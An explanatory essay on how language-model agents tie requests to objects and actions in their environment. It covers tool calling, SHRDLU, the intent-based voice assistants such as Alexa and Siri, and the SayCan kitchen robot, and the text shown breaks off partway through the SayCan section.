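# The grounding problem for language-model agents

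## What it takes to turn a request into an action

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In the early 2020s developers began connecting such models to software that can switch lamps, edit calendars, query databases or change code. An agent is a model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Its environment is whatever it acts on, and the state is the set of facts about that environment at a given moment, such as which lamps are on. Grounding means tying the words of a request to the particular objects, operations and conditions of that environment. A model can explain very well how people brighten rooms without having any information about which lamps a particular room has, what the software calls them, or whether they are already on.

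Su, in *Grounding Language Models to Real-World Environments*, a lecture from Ohio State University, defines the task as a function:

π : (u, E) → p, such that ⟦u⟧ = ⟦p⟧

Here u is the utterance, E is the environment, and p is a plan or program in a formal language. The double brackets stand for the denotation, which is whatever an expression picks out or brings about in E. For a question, the denotation is the answer. Su gives the example of a request for the latest released computer emulator developed in Java. The matching program collects the emulators in a database that use Java and returns the one with the latest release date. For a command, the denotation is a change in the world. "Bring me a cup of coffee" becomes a series of movements, from turning left to switching on the coffee maker. The equation holds only if running the program has the effect the speaker meant, so the same sentence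 needs a different program in a different house, and nobody can tell whether a program is right just by reading it.

Two exercises from the same lecture show that writing a correct program is harder than recognizing one. In the first, Su gives students the question of who has ever coached an ice hockey team in Canada, along with three candidate programs. One is about cricket and another returns teams instead of coaches, so anyone who reads English can find the right one. The second exercise asks for the classification of the M10 engine, and this time the student has to write the program. The answer contains the string `automotive.engine_type.used_in`, which is this database's name for the relation, and knowing a lot about engines does not help the student come up with it.

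### One request, six steps

Suppose that at four in the afternoon, someone in a living room tells a home assistant, "make it brighter in here". The room has a floor lamp at 70 percent, a ceiling light with a smart bulb, and a motorised blind, half closed. The assistant's device list also includes a lamp called "living room 2", which the owner moved to the hall last winter. To act on the request, the assistant has to settle six things, and it can get any of them wrong.

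1. Which objects does the speaker mean? Linguists call this reference resolution. "In here" names no lamp, only the place where the speaker happens to be. An assistant that selects every device with "living room" in its name will light up the hall.
2. Which operation fits? The software may offer one command to turn a lamp on, another to set its brightness and a third to open the blind. "Turn on", sent to a floor lamp that is already on, changes nothing.
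3. Which input values? The model writes 90, intending a percentage, but the brightness setting runs from 0 to 255. The lamp drops to about 35 percent.
4. What is the state now? "Brighter" is a comparison, so the right value depends on the current one. A model that picks 60 percent as a pleasant level, without looking, makes the room darker.
5. Do the preconditions hold? A precondition is something that must be true before an action can work. The assistant chooses the ceiling light, but somebody has turned it off at the wall, and a bulb without power receives no commands.
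6. Did the effect occur? The software replies "accepted", which means only that it passed the command along. The assistant announces that the room is brighter.

The steps don't have to happen in this order. An agent can begin with the fourth step by reading the state of every lamp, and what it finds may settle the others. Reading also leaves the state unchanged, whereas a write action changes it, sometimes permanently, as deleting a file may do. A bigger concern for developers is that most of these mistakes produce no error message. Targeting the hall lamp, sending a redundant "turn on" and setting the value to 60 are all valid commands, so the system will accept them.

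Just working out which object a phrase refers to can require many kinds of information. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) lists seven: category, physical properties, pointing, spatial relation to other things, position ("the top one"), function, and earlier mention in the conversation. Each needs its own data. A system with no record of colours can't identify "the red one", and finding "the knife drawer" requires knowing a household's habits. The paper also examines the instructions three people wrote after watching the same video of a task in a simulated kitchen. One called the table a round table with a tablecloth, another just "the table", and the third "the gray table". To identify the counter, one writer mentioned the blue plate on it and another the loaf of bread.

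The action a verb calls for also depends on context. "Cook", said to a robot with food already in the microwave, may only mean pressing a button. "Cook the potato in the microwave" also requires finding the potato and putting it in. "Cook an egg" doesn't say whether to boil, scramble or poach it, so the instruction is underspecified, meaning that its correct interpretation depends on facts the request does not state. "Make it brighter in here" is also underspecified, since the speaker may well have meant opening the blind if there is daylight outside.

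The sixth step depends on how the program expresses the request. In *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, Cohen, Liu and colleagues distinguish goal-based representations, which describe the state the world should be in, from action-based ones, which list what to do. "Avoid the red room" can become the logical formula "not in the red room" or the route "north, north, west, west, north, north". The formula works in any building and a monitor can check it at every moment, while the route fits one floor plan and doesn't include a way to check whether it succeeded. "Set the floor lamp to 90" is action-based, so an agent that sends it has to remember separately that the goal was a brighter room.

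### How a language model makes a tool call

A language model outputs text, so other software has to control the lamp. A program lets other programs use it through an API, a set of named operations and the inputs each accepts. A tool call is structured text in which the model names one of these operations and fills in its inputs. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the procedure in five stages, and other vendors' versions work in much the same way.

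The developer first sends the model the user's request together with a schema, a formal description of the available functions. For each function the schema gives a name, an explanation in ordinary language, and the inputs with their types and permitted values. OpenAI's servers insert these definitions into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, using a syntax on which the company has trained the model. The lamp controls thus reach the model as more text to read. In the second stage the model, if it finds that it needs a function, writes something like this in place of an answer:

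```
{"name": "set_brightness",
 "arguments": {"light": "floor_lamp", "percent": 90}}
```

So far the lamp has not changed. In the third stage, the developer's code reads the text, finds the matching function and runs it. In the fourth, that code sends the result back to the model with an identifier that links it to the call. The model's input now contains the definitions, the request, the call and the result. In the fifth stage, the model replies to the user or makes further calls, which repeat the loop.

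Under this arrangement, the model can know about the room only from the schema, the conversation, the results that come back, and whatever it learned in training about rooms in general. If the device list still puts the moved lamp in the living room, the model can't notice the error until a result contradicts the list. If the brightness function returns "ok" and never a reading from the lamp, the model can't carry out the sixth step, however capable it is.

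Much of OpenAI's advice to developers is about leaving less for the model to do. A function with one true-or-false input for "on" and another for "off" permits a call that sets both to true, so OpenAI recommends fixed lists of values that rule this out. It also advises developers not to ask the model for values their code already has. If a customer has already chosen an order to refund from a menu, the refund function should not take an order number. Similarly, in the living-room example, the code can supply the room where the microphone is. OpenAI also recommends combining two functions that always run one after the other and, as a soft limit, offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. It suggests testing a function by considering whether an intern could use it correctly with only the information the model gets. If the intern would have to ask whether brightness runs to 100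 or to 255, the schema is missing information.

### Valid form and the right lamp

A model that writes freely sometimes writes calls that no program can read. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists common errors such as broken syntax, missing required fields, and a word where the schema requires a number. Vendors now offer a mode that prevents these errors. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the method as grammar-constrained sampling. A model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The constraint removes all tokens that could not continue a valid call, and the model picks from the rest. Su gives an example for a database language, in which the first token must be an opening bracket and the next may be AND, JOIN or ARGMAX. OpenAI makes a similar promise for its strict mode,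 provided the schema uses only features the mode supports.

The guarantee covers only syntax. A call that sets "floor_lamp" to 90 and one that sets "living_room_2" to 90 both match the schema, but only one of them brightens the living room. A fixed list of device names prevents the model from naming a lamp that doesn't exist, and a developer could rebuild the list before every request so that it holds only devices with power, which would handle part of the fifth step. But the hall lamp has power too, so a call that wrongly chose it would still match the schema. In Su's notation, the constraint ensures that p is a well-formed program in the formal language, but not that ⟦u⟧ = ⟦p⟧.

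Su describes a valid program that gives the wrong result. Asked which TV song Neil Diamond composed, a system under constrained decoding began correctly by collecting his compositions. It then looked for recordings of those songs and dropped the restriction to TV songs, even though every token was legal. Su calls the method shortsighted because a choice that the rules permit early on can lead to a useless program several steps later.

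The remedy in the lecture is Pangu, a system by Yu Gu, Xiang Deng and Su. A conventional search program explores the database and proposes candidate programs that are valid there, starting with small pieces and extending them, while the language model only ranks the candidates. This turns the hard exercise about the M10 engine into the easy one about hockey coaches. On GraphQuestions, a set of database questions that differ in kind from the training examples, Pangu with the model T5-3B scored 62.2 out of 100 on F1, which measures how well the returned answers match the correct ones. The best earlier system scored 34.3. On WebQSP, where the test questions resembled the training data, the gain was slight, from 78.8 to 79.6. T5-3B is far weaker than the models of 2026, so the absolute scores mean little now. Still, Pangu considered only valid programs and fell nearly 38 points short of a perfect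 score on GraphQuestions, which shows how much can go wrong even when validity is guaranteed.

### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program that took typed English through almost all of the six steps. It became known as SHRDLU, after its robot. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes a robot with one hand and an eye, facing a table with a box and some toy blocks and pyramids. The robot and table existed only on a display screen. The program had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds to process each sentence.

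The table was a list of assertions in the computer's memory. One recorded that object B5 was a pyramid, others gave its colour, size and coordinates, and still others recorded which objects rested on which. Winograd defined words as small programs that combined to turn a phrase into a search through this list. "A big red block" became a set of conditions, and the search returned an object that met them. When the user typed "grasp the pyramid" and the scene contained three, the program replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. A few exchanges later, it could identify "the pyramid" because the conversation had just mentioned one. The sentence "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two grammatical readings, and in one of them the pyramid is already on the block. The program checked this reading against the scene, found that it made no sense there, and used the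 other.

Winograd wrote the preconditions into the procedure for each action. To grasp a block, the program first checked that it was something the hand could pick up. If the hand was holding another object, the program put that object down in a free space on the table. If anything stood on top of the block, the program cleared it away, which could mean running the grasping procedure again for each object in the pile. It planned the whole sequence before moving, and when a later step proved impossible, it went back and tried a different arrangement. So when told to "pick up a big red block", the program first had the hand lift away a green block that the command hadn't mentioned.

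All this depended on the program having every fact about a very small world from the start. Blocks could not rotate. There were five colours, three shapes and three elementary motions: move the hand, grasp, let go. Nothing on the table changed unless the robot changed it, so the record could not go out of date. The sixth step was hardly needed, because the screen drew its picture from the same assertions that the planner changed, and so the picture always matched the record. A home assistant's device list can go out of date, as it did when the lamp was moved to the hall last winter.

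Winograd acknowledged SHRDLU's simplifications. In its physics, each object rests on exactly one other, so the program could not recognise a simple bridge as supported. Winograd noted that a real robot would need a much more general idea of support. To work in a household, the program would need almost every concept generalised in the same way, and new definitions for each new device and turn of phrase. Lindes and Skiker judge that SHRDLU could not generalise to new environments or to ambiguous language.

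Some critics saw a more basic problem than the amount of work. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, recall that researchers hoped to make such "microworlds" gradually more realistic and then join them together. They argue that this plan rested on a mistake about everyday life. The world of business or of the theatre is not self-contained, they say, because it makes sense only to someone who already shares a background of common human concerns, and that background may consist of skills that nobody can write out as facts and rules. Winograd came to a similar view, and they quote him on "the difficulty of formalizing the common sense background".

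This has held up well as a forecast about hand-written knowledge. Language models absorbed a great deal of common sense from text, without anyone having to formalise it. They are neural networks, the line of research that Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought the field had abandoned too early. Cohen and colleagues observe that translating human language into a formal one has become much easier as a result. They see the remaining questions as which formal language suits a robot, who or what supplies it, and how its symbols attach to real things. A language model has far more information than SHRDLU had about what people want when they ask for a brighter room, but it doesn't start with a complete and current record of the place where it has to act, as SHRDLU did. The commercial voice assistants that came between the two had less of both kinds of information. They sorted each utterance into one of a fixed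 set of commands and filled in the command's details.

### Harnad's problem, and grounding in sources

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word "grounding" for a different question. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could have meaning of their own, rather than meaning that is, in his words, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner goes from one definition to another without ever reaching the things the words stand for.

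The argument resembles John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following a rule book. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad's argument differs in that it covers only programs that manipulate symbols, while Searle's also covers neural networks, and in that Harnad thought the problem could be solved. He proposed a hybrid in which a network would tie symbols to nonsymbolic representations, such as analogues of how things look or the features that all members of a category share. The dispute has since shifted to language models. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) applies Harnad's objection to any system that connects its internal representations to one another by statistical association but never to the world.

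Whether a system's symbols mean anything to it does not settle whether it can carry out a request correctly. By Harnad's standard, SHRDLU's symbols meant nothing to the program, since "B5" stood for a pyramid only because Winograd read it that way. SHRDLU still put the right pyramid in the right place. A houseguest who knows exactly what a lamp is can still press the wrong switch.

Lindes and Skiker, who want to build a robot, hold that a machine can't understand language until words are connected to sensory and motor experience. This is plausible for a machine that has to find and hold a knife, but less so for an agent that works in a database, where there are only records and nothing to see or touch.

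Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "functional grounding" for a concept much closer to Su's definition. A system is functionally grounded to the extent that its internal processing can model, predict and control what happens in a particular environment, which may be simulated, with its own physics. They give three reasons why a language model may fall short: it is trained to predict the next word rather than to solve problems, it cannot intervene in the environment to find out what causes what, and it does not learn from the results of its own actions. To address these problems, they put the 780-million-parameter model Flan-T5 into a grid world described in text, with six commands such as "turn left" and "pick up", and adjusted the model according to whether it reached its goals.

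Companies that sell AI search and question-answering also use "grounding" to mean backing an answer with sources. The system retrieves documents and ties its statements to passages in them. An answer is grounded in this sense if the documents support it, so a system can produce one without changing anything in the world or having information about the world's current state. For example, an assistant might cite the correct page of the lamp's manual but send the command to the hall by mistake.

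## Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant before language models

Apple launched Siri in 2011, and Google launched Google Now in 2012. By 2015 Microsoft had Cortana and Amazon had Alexa, and Google Assistant came out in 2016. Alexa was in more than 100 million homes by early 2019, according to *How Alexa Dropped the Ball on Being the Top Conversational System* by Mihail Eric (2024), a former Amazon research scientist. Up to 2022 these products shared one basic design, in which developers listed in advance every command the assistant could carry out, and the software matched each utterance to the command it most resembled.

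### One command on its way to a lamp

An Amazon speaker listens only for its wake word until a customer says something like "Alexa, turn on the desk light." Apple explains how this works for "Hey Siri". A very small speech recognizer runs all the time, and a neural network estimates from moment to moment which speech sounds it is picking up. A calculation then combines these estimates into a score for how likely it is that somebody said the phrase. If the score is high enough, the full system starts and treats what follows as a command.

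Alexa then converts the rest of the sound into text. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), Amazon's account of the architecture, describes how this works inside an app from an outside developer. The recognizer combines a general statistical model of word sequences with a grammar of the sentences the developer expects, so it is more likely to transcribe a mumbled phrase as one of those sentences.

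The software then sorts the utterance. *Efficient Large-Scale Domain Classification with Personalized Attention* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018), also from Amazon, describes the usual steps. The software first picks a domain, a family of related commands such as calendar or local search. Within the domain it picks an intent, the type of command, and then fills the intent's slots, which are blanks for particular words from the utterance. Here the domain is the smart home, the intent is to turn something on, and the only slot holds the words "desk light".

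The software still has to match those words to a particular lamp. An Amazon developer tutorial shows the record for a sample dimmer, which contains an identifier, a "friendly name" ("Desk Light"), whether the device is reachable, and five permitted actions: turn on, turn off, set a percentage, raise it, and lower it. The customer has to use the friendly name. The software can't match "the lamp next to the computer" because the record doesn't include what is next to the lamp. The raise and lower actions do solve a problem from the living-room example, because they let Alexa pass on "brighter" without first reading the current level.

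Alexa now sends a short message to a service run by the lamp's manufacturer. In Amazon's documented format, the message specifies the operation, `TurnOn`, and the device, and the service then switches on the lamp. Alexa can also request the device's current state from the service, and the service can report changes unprompted, for instance when somebody uses the switch by hand. The design therefore allowed Alexa to check the state before acting and the effect afterwards, but Amazon's specification limited this to properties that the manufacturer had declared it could report.

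### How a developer defined an intent

Amazon wrote the commands for lamps, timers and music itself. From the mid-2010s it also let outside developers add commands of their own, using a set of tools called the Alexa Skills Kit. Kumar and colleagues reproduce a sample definition for a horoscope app, which in condensed form looks like this:

```
Intent:  GetHoroscope
Slots:   Sign   (type ZODIAC_SIGNS)
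         Date   (type AMAZON.DATE)

Sample utterances:
   get me my horoscope
   {Sign}
   what is the horoscope for {Sign}
   what will the horoscope for {Sign} be on {Date}
```

The curly brackets mark the slots. The developer supplies the list of zodiac signs, and Amazon supplies the date type, which converts expressions like "today" or "next Friday" into a calendar date. If a customer asks what the horoscope for Leo will be on Friday, the developer's server receives the name `GetHoroscope`, the value "Leo" and a date, so it doesn't have to interpret the sentence itself. Kumar and colleagues compare an intent to a function and its slots to the function's parameters, so the result has much the same shape as a language model's tool call. A language model arrives at the call by reading a description of what each function does, whereas Alexa compared the utterance with examples of what people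 might say.

Alexa matched a user's words to an intent in two ways. One component, compiled directly from the developer's sample utterances, recognized any sentence that exactly matched one of them. A statistical model handled the rest. Amazon's *Design the Sample Utterances and Intents for Your Skill* gives the example of a weather intent with five sample phrasings, including "what is the weather" and "today's weather". "How is the weather today?" is not among them, but it will most likely reach the right intent because it is about as long as the samples and has the same keywords.

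"Get me my horoscope" leaves both slots empty, and the app can't do much without a sign. A developer could mark a slot as required and write the question Alexa should ask to fill it. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* also describes rules that reject unsuitable values and a confirmation step before the app acts. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a customer asks for a cab, Alexa asks where to, the customer answers "Portland", and Alexa checks that this means Portland, Oregon. This is a sensible way to handle an underspecified instruction, as long as the developer has foreseen which fact will be missing.

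### Calendars and calipers

A short list of commands makes a voice assistant surprisingly tolerant of speech recognition errors. Ian Bicking, a programmer who worked on Mozilla's voice assistant for Firefox, explains why in a 2023 essay. If the recognizer mishears "what's next on my calendar" as "what's next on my caliper", a classifier still picks the closest match among its commands. No command involves calipers, and the rest of the sentence resembles a calendar request, so the user hears about the next meeting. GPT-3, a 2020 language model that Bicking was testing, took the words literally and attempted a creative answer about calipers. Bicking considered this a challenge rather than a fatal flaw.

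This tolerance applies to the choice of command but much less to the slots. A system can recover from a garbled "play" because only a few commands are possible, but the name of a little-known band is one of millions. Talking to Computers' *Why Voice Failed as a Platform*, an essay by a developer who had written a book on apps for Alexa and Google Assistant, names obscure musicians as a typical point of failure. Each added concept also makes an error more likely. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on Voice Interfaces*, Bicking (2020) supposes that a system gets a single concept right 95 percent of the time. The chance of getting a whole sentence right falls to about 90 percent with two concepts, and would be 86 percent with three. Users therefore do better with several small commands, since they can correct a mistake before the next command builds on it.

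Predictability was another advantage. Bicking was skeptical of assistants that adapt to their users, because people learn faster than machines and can work around a mistake if the system makes it consistently. The models were also small. Amazon's tools built one in a minute at most, so a developer could add a phrase and test it almost immediately.

### The price of a closed list

Developers had to anticipate every command and the ways people would ask for it. Amazon's *Best Practices for Sample Utterances and Custom Slot Type Values* advises them to try many phrasings themselves and, if they can watch other people testing the app, to note what those people say. Pete Warden, an engineer who works on speech interfaces, shows how this can fail with a sample pattern from Microsoft's Azure service for choosing a floor in a building. The pattern accepts an optional "go" or "take me", then "to",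 then "floor" or "level", then the floor's name. It doesn't match "go to six" or "six please". Warden makes the same complaint about Alexa, where "living room lights on" may work and "turn on the lights in the living room" may not. The statistical models reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

Adding commands could also break old ones. Any two intents may overlap, and the system then has to choose between them, so a new handler can upset the balance among existing ones, according to Bicking. SHRDLU could interpret sentences that nobody had listed, but an assistant built on intents mostly couldn't. Even if it handled "turn on the desk light" well, it could handle "turn on the desk light when it gets dark" only if a developer had provided for conditions.

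Users couldn't see which functions a voice assistant supported. A web page or phone app shows its buttons, but a speaker shows nothing, so the only way to find out whether it can do something is to ask. If the request fails, users can't tell whether the function is missing or the wording was wrong. Amazon and others tried having the assistant volunteer suggestions ("by the way, did you know you can…"), which Talking to Computers calls clunky because the information comes when nobody wants it.

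### What users told Luger and Sellen

*Like Having a Really bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) provides the most detailed early evidence of how people coped. Between November 2014 and February 2015, the two Microsoft researchers interviewed nine men and five women who described themselves as regular users of a voice assistant and had used one for at least a month. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now and one used Cortana, including two who used both Siri and Google Now. Most were British. The interviews lasted about 20 to 50 minutes.

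All 14 users had learned to drop words that weren't keywords, avoid colloquial expressions, speak more slowly, and in some cases change their accent. Many would begin with an ordinary question, such as whether to take an umbrella, and then simplify it until something worked. One user, Viv, had concluded that only the word "weather" mattered, which is roughly how a keyword-based classifier behaves.

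Half of the participants told Luger and Sellen that they did not know what their assistant could do. Some assumed it could do very little, and others felt overwhelmed by the possibilities. Most gave up on a task after two to six failures and then used the assistant for simple things, mainly the weather and reminders. Hardly anyone would let it place a phone call, because they feared it would ring the wrong person. For anything complicated, all of them wanted to check the result on a screen, even though they talked to their phones mainly to keep their hands and eyes free.

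Follow-up questions also regularly caused trouble. When Allan, a doctoral student, asked Siri about today's weather and then about tomorrow, Siri would offer to search the web for "what about tomorrow". The second question makes sense only with the first, but Siri classified it separately. Even SHRDLU could draw on earlier exchanges, though only in its tiny world.

A consultant called Graham had more success than most participants. He wanted Siri to remind him to call his mother when he arrived at his father's house. The request worked after he told Siri which of his contacts were his parents and made sure both entries had addresses. Graham had in effect done the grounding himself by entering the facts that connected "mom" and "my father's house" to a phone number and a place. Only he and one other participant, a telecare advisor who wanted to use Siri with clients, were willing to do that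 work.

Nearly everyone had started by playing with the assistant, and its scripted jokes made the disappointment worse by suggesting far more intelligence than it had. People with little technical knowledge kept their high expectations the longest and often blamed themselves when a command failed. The paper's title quotes one of them, Sarah.

Luger and Sellen's study had only fourteen volunteers, too few to show how common any of this was. But they recruited regular users, and including people who had tried an assistant once and given up would hardly have made the findings more favourable. The study also predates the spread of smart speakers in Britain. Later evidence suggests that the range of uses stayed narrow. Bicking's list for 2020 consists of factual searches, weather, timers, reminders and switching lights, and he describes what people do with assistants as "stable and frozen".

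### Skills, Actions and 171 apps called Cat Facts

Amazon hoped outside developers would add to what Alexa could do. It called their apps skills, and Google called its equivalent Actions. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018) describes how developers on both platforms registered a name for their app with the platform and ran the app on their own server. By November 2017 there were more than 25,000 skills. *SkillVet* (2021) counted 112,029 across Amazon's national marketplaces.

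To open a skill, a customer normally had to say its name, as in "Alexa, open Jeopardy" or "Alexa, ask Daily Horoscopes about Taurus". The spoken name sometimes differed from the name in the store. For example, the spoken name for "The Dog Feeder" was "the dog". According to Kim and colleagues, users tended to forget both the names and the sentence patterns.

Skill names weren't unique either. *SkillVet* found 24,468 skills, more than a fifth of the total, that shared their spoken name with at least one other. Some of these pairs were in different countries, so no customer would run into both. Still, the name "Cat Facts" appeared 171 times in the English-language marketplaces, possibly because the platforms offered free templates for skills that recite facts. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) notes that it was unclear how Alexa chose between skills with the same name. Amazon had allowed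 duplicate names on purpose. Kumar and colleagues explain that the company didn't want early developers to take all the good names, and that it expected customers to settle any ambiguity when they enabled a skill.

The requirement to name a skill was also deliberate. Amazon kept each skill in a sandbox to stop outside developers from interfering with the commands it had built itself. Alexa's own functions were unavailable until the skill ended. Kumar and colleagues admit that this made the interaction less natural. It also prevented skills from sharing what a customer had just said. Eric describes the result as a committee of independent bots, each with its own agenda.

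Kim and colleagues tried to let customers use skills without naming them. Designers could keep commands from overlapping when there were only 10 to 20 built-in domains, but Alexa had over 50 skills for recipes alone. To train a classifier, the team took past requests like "Ask Uber to get me a car", removed the name, and used "get me a car" as an example of a request Uber could handle. This assumes that people phrase a request the same way whether or not they name a skill. The classifier also took into account which skills the customer had enabled, which made it significantly more accurate in tests with 1,500 skills. That makes sense, because the right skill for "get me a car" depends on which car service the customer uses, and the request doesn't include that information.

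Neither platform became what its owner had hoped. Google shut down Conversational Actions, its equivalent of skills, in June 2023. Amazon has kept skills but gradually withdrawn support for their developers. Its *Deprecated Features* lists the end of a developer rewards program in July 2024 and of a toolkit for routines in May 2026. The media company Plex disabled its skill in June 2026. It is less clear whether old skills work on Alexa+, the version Amazon rebuilt on language models. Amazon's help pages explain how to reach them there, but *Skills on Alexa+*, by Aiir, a company that makes skills for radio stations, found no apparent backward compatibility during the early rollout. The successors to skills are called "add-ons", and Amazon promises in *Alexa+ Add-ons* that customers won't have to remember names to use them.

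### The losses of 2022

In November 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, based on internal documents, that Amazon's devices unit had lost more than $5 billion a year "in recent years". Less than a week later *The New York Times* reported that Amazon was about to lay off roughly 10,000 people, and that the devices division would be hit hardest. In the *Fortune* newsletter *Alexa, why is your department shrinking?*, Carpenter (2022) relays both reports.

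These numbers cover more than Alexa, though people often quote them as if they described it alone. The $5 billion is an annual operating loss for the whole devices business, which includes Amazon's other hardware. The 10,000 layoffs covered corporate and technology jobs across the company. Talking to Computers attributes another common figure, a $3 billion loss in a single quarter of 2022, to Amazon's hardware group. *Business Insider* had reported that loss for the first quarter and for a larger unit, Worldwide Digital, which also included the Prime Video streaming service, although it attributed most of the loss to Alexa and devices. None of the three reports gives a separate figure for Alexa.

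Talking to Computers cites a figure of 87.7 million American adults with a smart speaker in 2021, about a third of the adult population, and surveys in which owners kept using them. But the *Journal*'s sources said many customers used Alexa for only a few functions, which brought in very little money.

### Why the assistants stayed small

One explanation is that the assistants were too bad at turning speech into action. Warden thinks brittle patterns are a big reason why so few people use voice interfaces. *Talking to Computers* puts the difficulty of finding out what is possible first, and errors of recognition and understanding second. The MIT scientist Boris Katz, whose question-answering system from the 1980s had influenced the assistants, called them "so incredibly stupid" in an interview with Knight (2019), *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed*. His example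 was a book that won't fit in a box "because it is too small", where a listener has to know that "it" means the box. Katz was right about the assistants of the time, but wrong to expect that training on large amounts of text would not solve the problem. Language models now handle such sentences easily.

Carpenter points to money instead. Amazon earned little on the speakers, and people don't pay to set timers. Shopping was supposed to make up for this, but in a 2020 survey by eMarketer and Bizrate Insights, only 2 percent of respondents regularly shopped by voice, and 63 percent had no interest in it. Poor understanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since reordering detergent is about as simple as a spoken command gets and Amazon had a strong incentive to make it work. Still, some of those 63 percent may have expected it to go wrong, as Luger and Sellen's participants did with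 phone calls. Bicking argues that buying things involves preferences that people work out while looking at the options. He compares having an agent order dinner to asking the waiter to choose for you.

Eric blames the way Amazon was organized. He worked in Alexa's research group for two and a half years from early 2019, and says that it built large language models well before ChatGPT, most of which never reached customers. Getting access to internal data took weeks. His team found that annotators had been mislabeling thousands of examples a day for months. Correcting their instructions would have taken months of approvals, and no manager had a career reason to seek them. Separate teams worked on the same problems and avoided sharing results. This is one person's account, and it reflects a researcher's view of which projects deserved support, but *Fortune* heard similar complaints from other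 former employees in 2024.

Amazon's management can't be the main reason for the narrow use, because Google, Apple, Microsoft and Samsung had different organizations and none of them built a successful platform for voice apps either. All five assistants had a closed list of commands and an interface that hid it. The lack of revenue better explains why this hurt Amazon so much. Apple could treat Siri as one more feature of a profitable phone, while Amazon sold cheap speakers and needed people to use them in ways that earned money. Eric's account is most convincing on the smaller question of why a company with early language models and a huge number of speakers in people's homes was still matching utterances to intents in 2022. Even he calls the skills program premature for what conversational systems could do at the time.

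## SayCan, a kitchen robot that checked what it could do

In 2022, while Alexa was still matching requests to a fixed list of commands, robotics researchers began trying language models on household chores. A model such as GPT-3 could describe how to do almost any chore, including many that no developer had listed. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), Huang, Abbeel and colleagues tested whether a simulated character could follow such descriptions. They asked models for step-by-step plans for tasks like "make breakfast" and ran the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated household that accepts only certain actions, such as "open fridge".

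Human judges rated 78 percent of the plans from the largest GPT-3 as correct, compared with 70 percent of plans that people had written, but only 8 percent of GPT-3's plans could run in the simulator. A plan might include a verb the simulator didn't have, or a step that took milk out of a fridge that was still closed.

To repair the plans, Huang and colleagues added a second, smaller language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. Each time the planning model wrote a step, the second model compared it with every action the simulator permitted and substituted the one closest in meaning. The planning model then continued from the substituted step, so that the rest of the plan would fit what the character would actually do.

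With Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, the repair raised the share of executable plans from 18 to 79 percent. But the share that judges considered correct fell from 65 to 55 percent, and with GPT-3 it fell from 78 to 66 percent. Some of the meaning gets lost because the closest permitted action may still be quite different from the intended one. If a simulator has no action for wiping, for example, a plan to clean up a spill can turn into a series of permitted steps that don't clean it up. Voice assistants that took "caliper" for "calendar" relied on the same closest-match rule, which fails when nothing on the list fits.

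The repair also didn't account for the current state of the room. How the robot should fetch an apple depends on whether an apple is in view and whether the robot is already holding one, but the planning model had no information about either.

### Useful, and possible right now

Three months later, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presented SayCan, a Google system that did take the room into account. It controlled a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper in an office kitchen. The robot had skills, short behaviours such as picking up an apple or driving to the table, each labelled in ordinary English. The team defined 551 skills and used those that worked reliably enough to combine into longer tasks.

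SayCan uses the language model to score the robot's skills instead of letting it write its own steps. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so the program gives it the user's request and gets a probability for each skill label as the next line of the plan. The plan therefore can't include using a vacuum cleaner if the robot has no skill for it, and no second model has to translate the language model's output into skills.

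A skill may be on the list and still be impossible at the moment. SayCan therefore also uses an estimate of how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's present position, given what its camera shows. Ahn and colleagues call this an affordance function. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for an action that a situation makes available to a particular creature, and in robotics it means an action that the present situation allows this robot to perform. The program multiplies the two numbers and picks the skill with the highest product:

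next skill = arg max over ℓ of p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ)

Here ℓ is a skill's label, i is the instruction, s is the current state and c is the skill's successful completion. The first factor is the language model's probability that the skill is a useful next step, and the second is the estimated chance that it will work. "Arg max" means the label with the largest product. The robot performs that skill, the program adds its label to the plan, and the calculation repeats until "done" has the largest product.

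Multiplying is justified if a skill that succeeds advances the task with the probability the language model assigned it, and a skill that fails contributes nothing. The second assumption is a little generous, because a robot that drops a glass has made the task harder, and the formula treats this the same as not moving.

### Where the success estimate came from

Ahn and colleagues trained the estimate with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error based on rewards. A simulated copy of the robot tried to perform a skill and received a reward of 1 at the end if it succeeded and 0 if it didn't. From these attempts a neural network learned a function Q(s, a), which predicts the eventual reward for making movement a in state s. During training, the program adjusted the network so that each prediction agreed with the one a moment later:

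Q(s, a) ≈ r + Q(s′, a′)

The reward r is zero until the last movement, and s′ and a′ are the next state and movement. A success at the end thus raises the prediction for the movement before it, then for the one before that, and so on back to the start. Since the total reward can only be 0 or 1, the average reward from a state is the probability of success. If there is no sponge in the picture, attempts to pick one up fail, and the network learns to give such pictures a low value.

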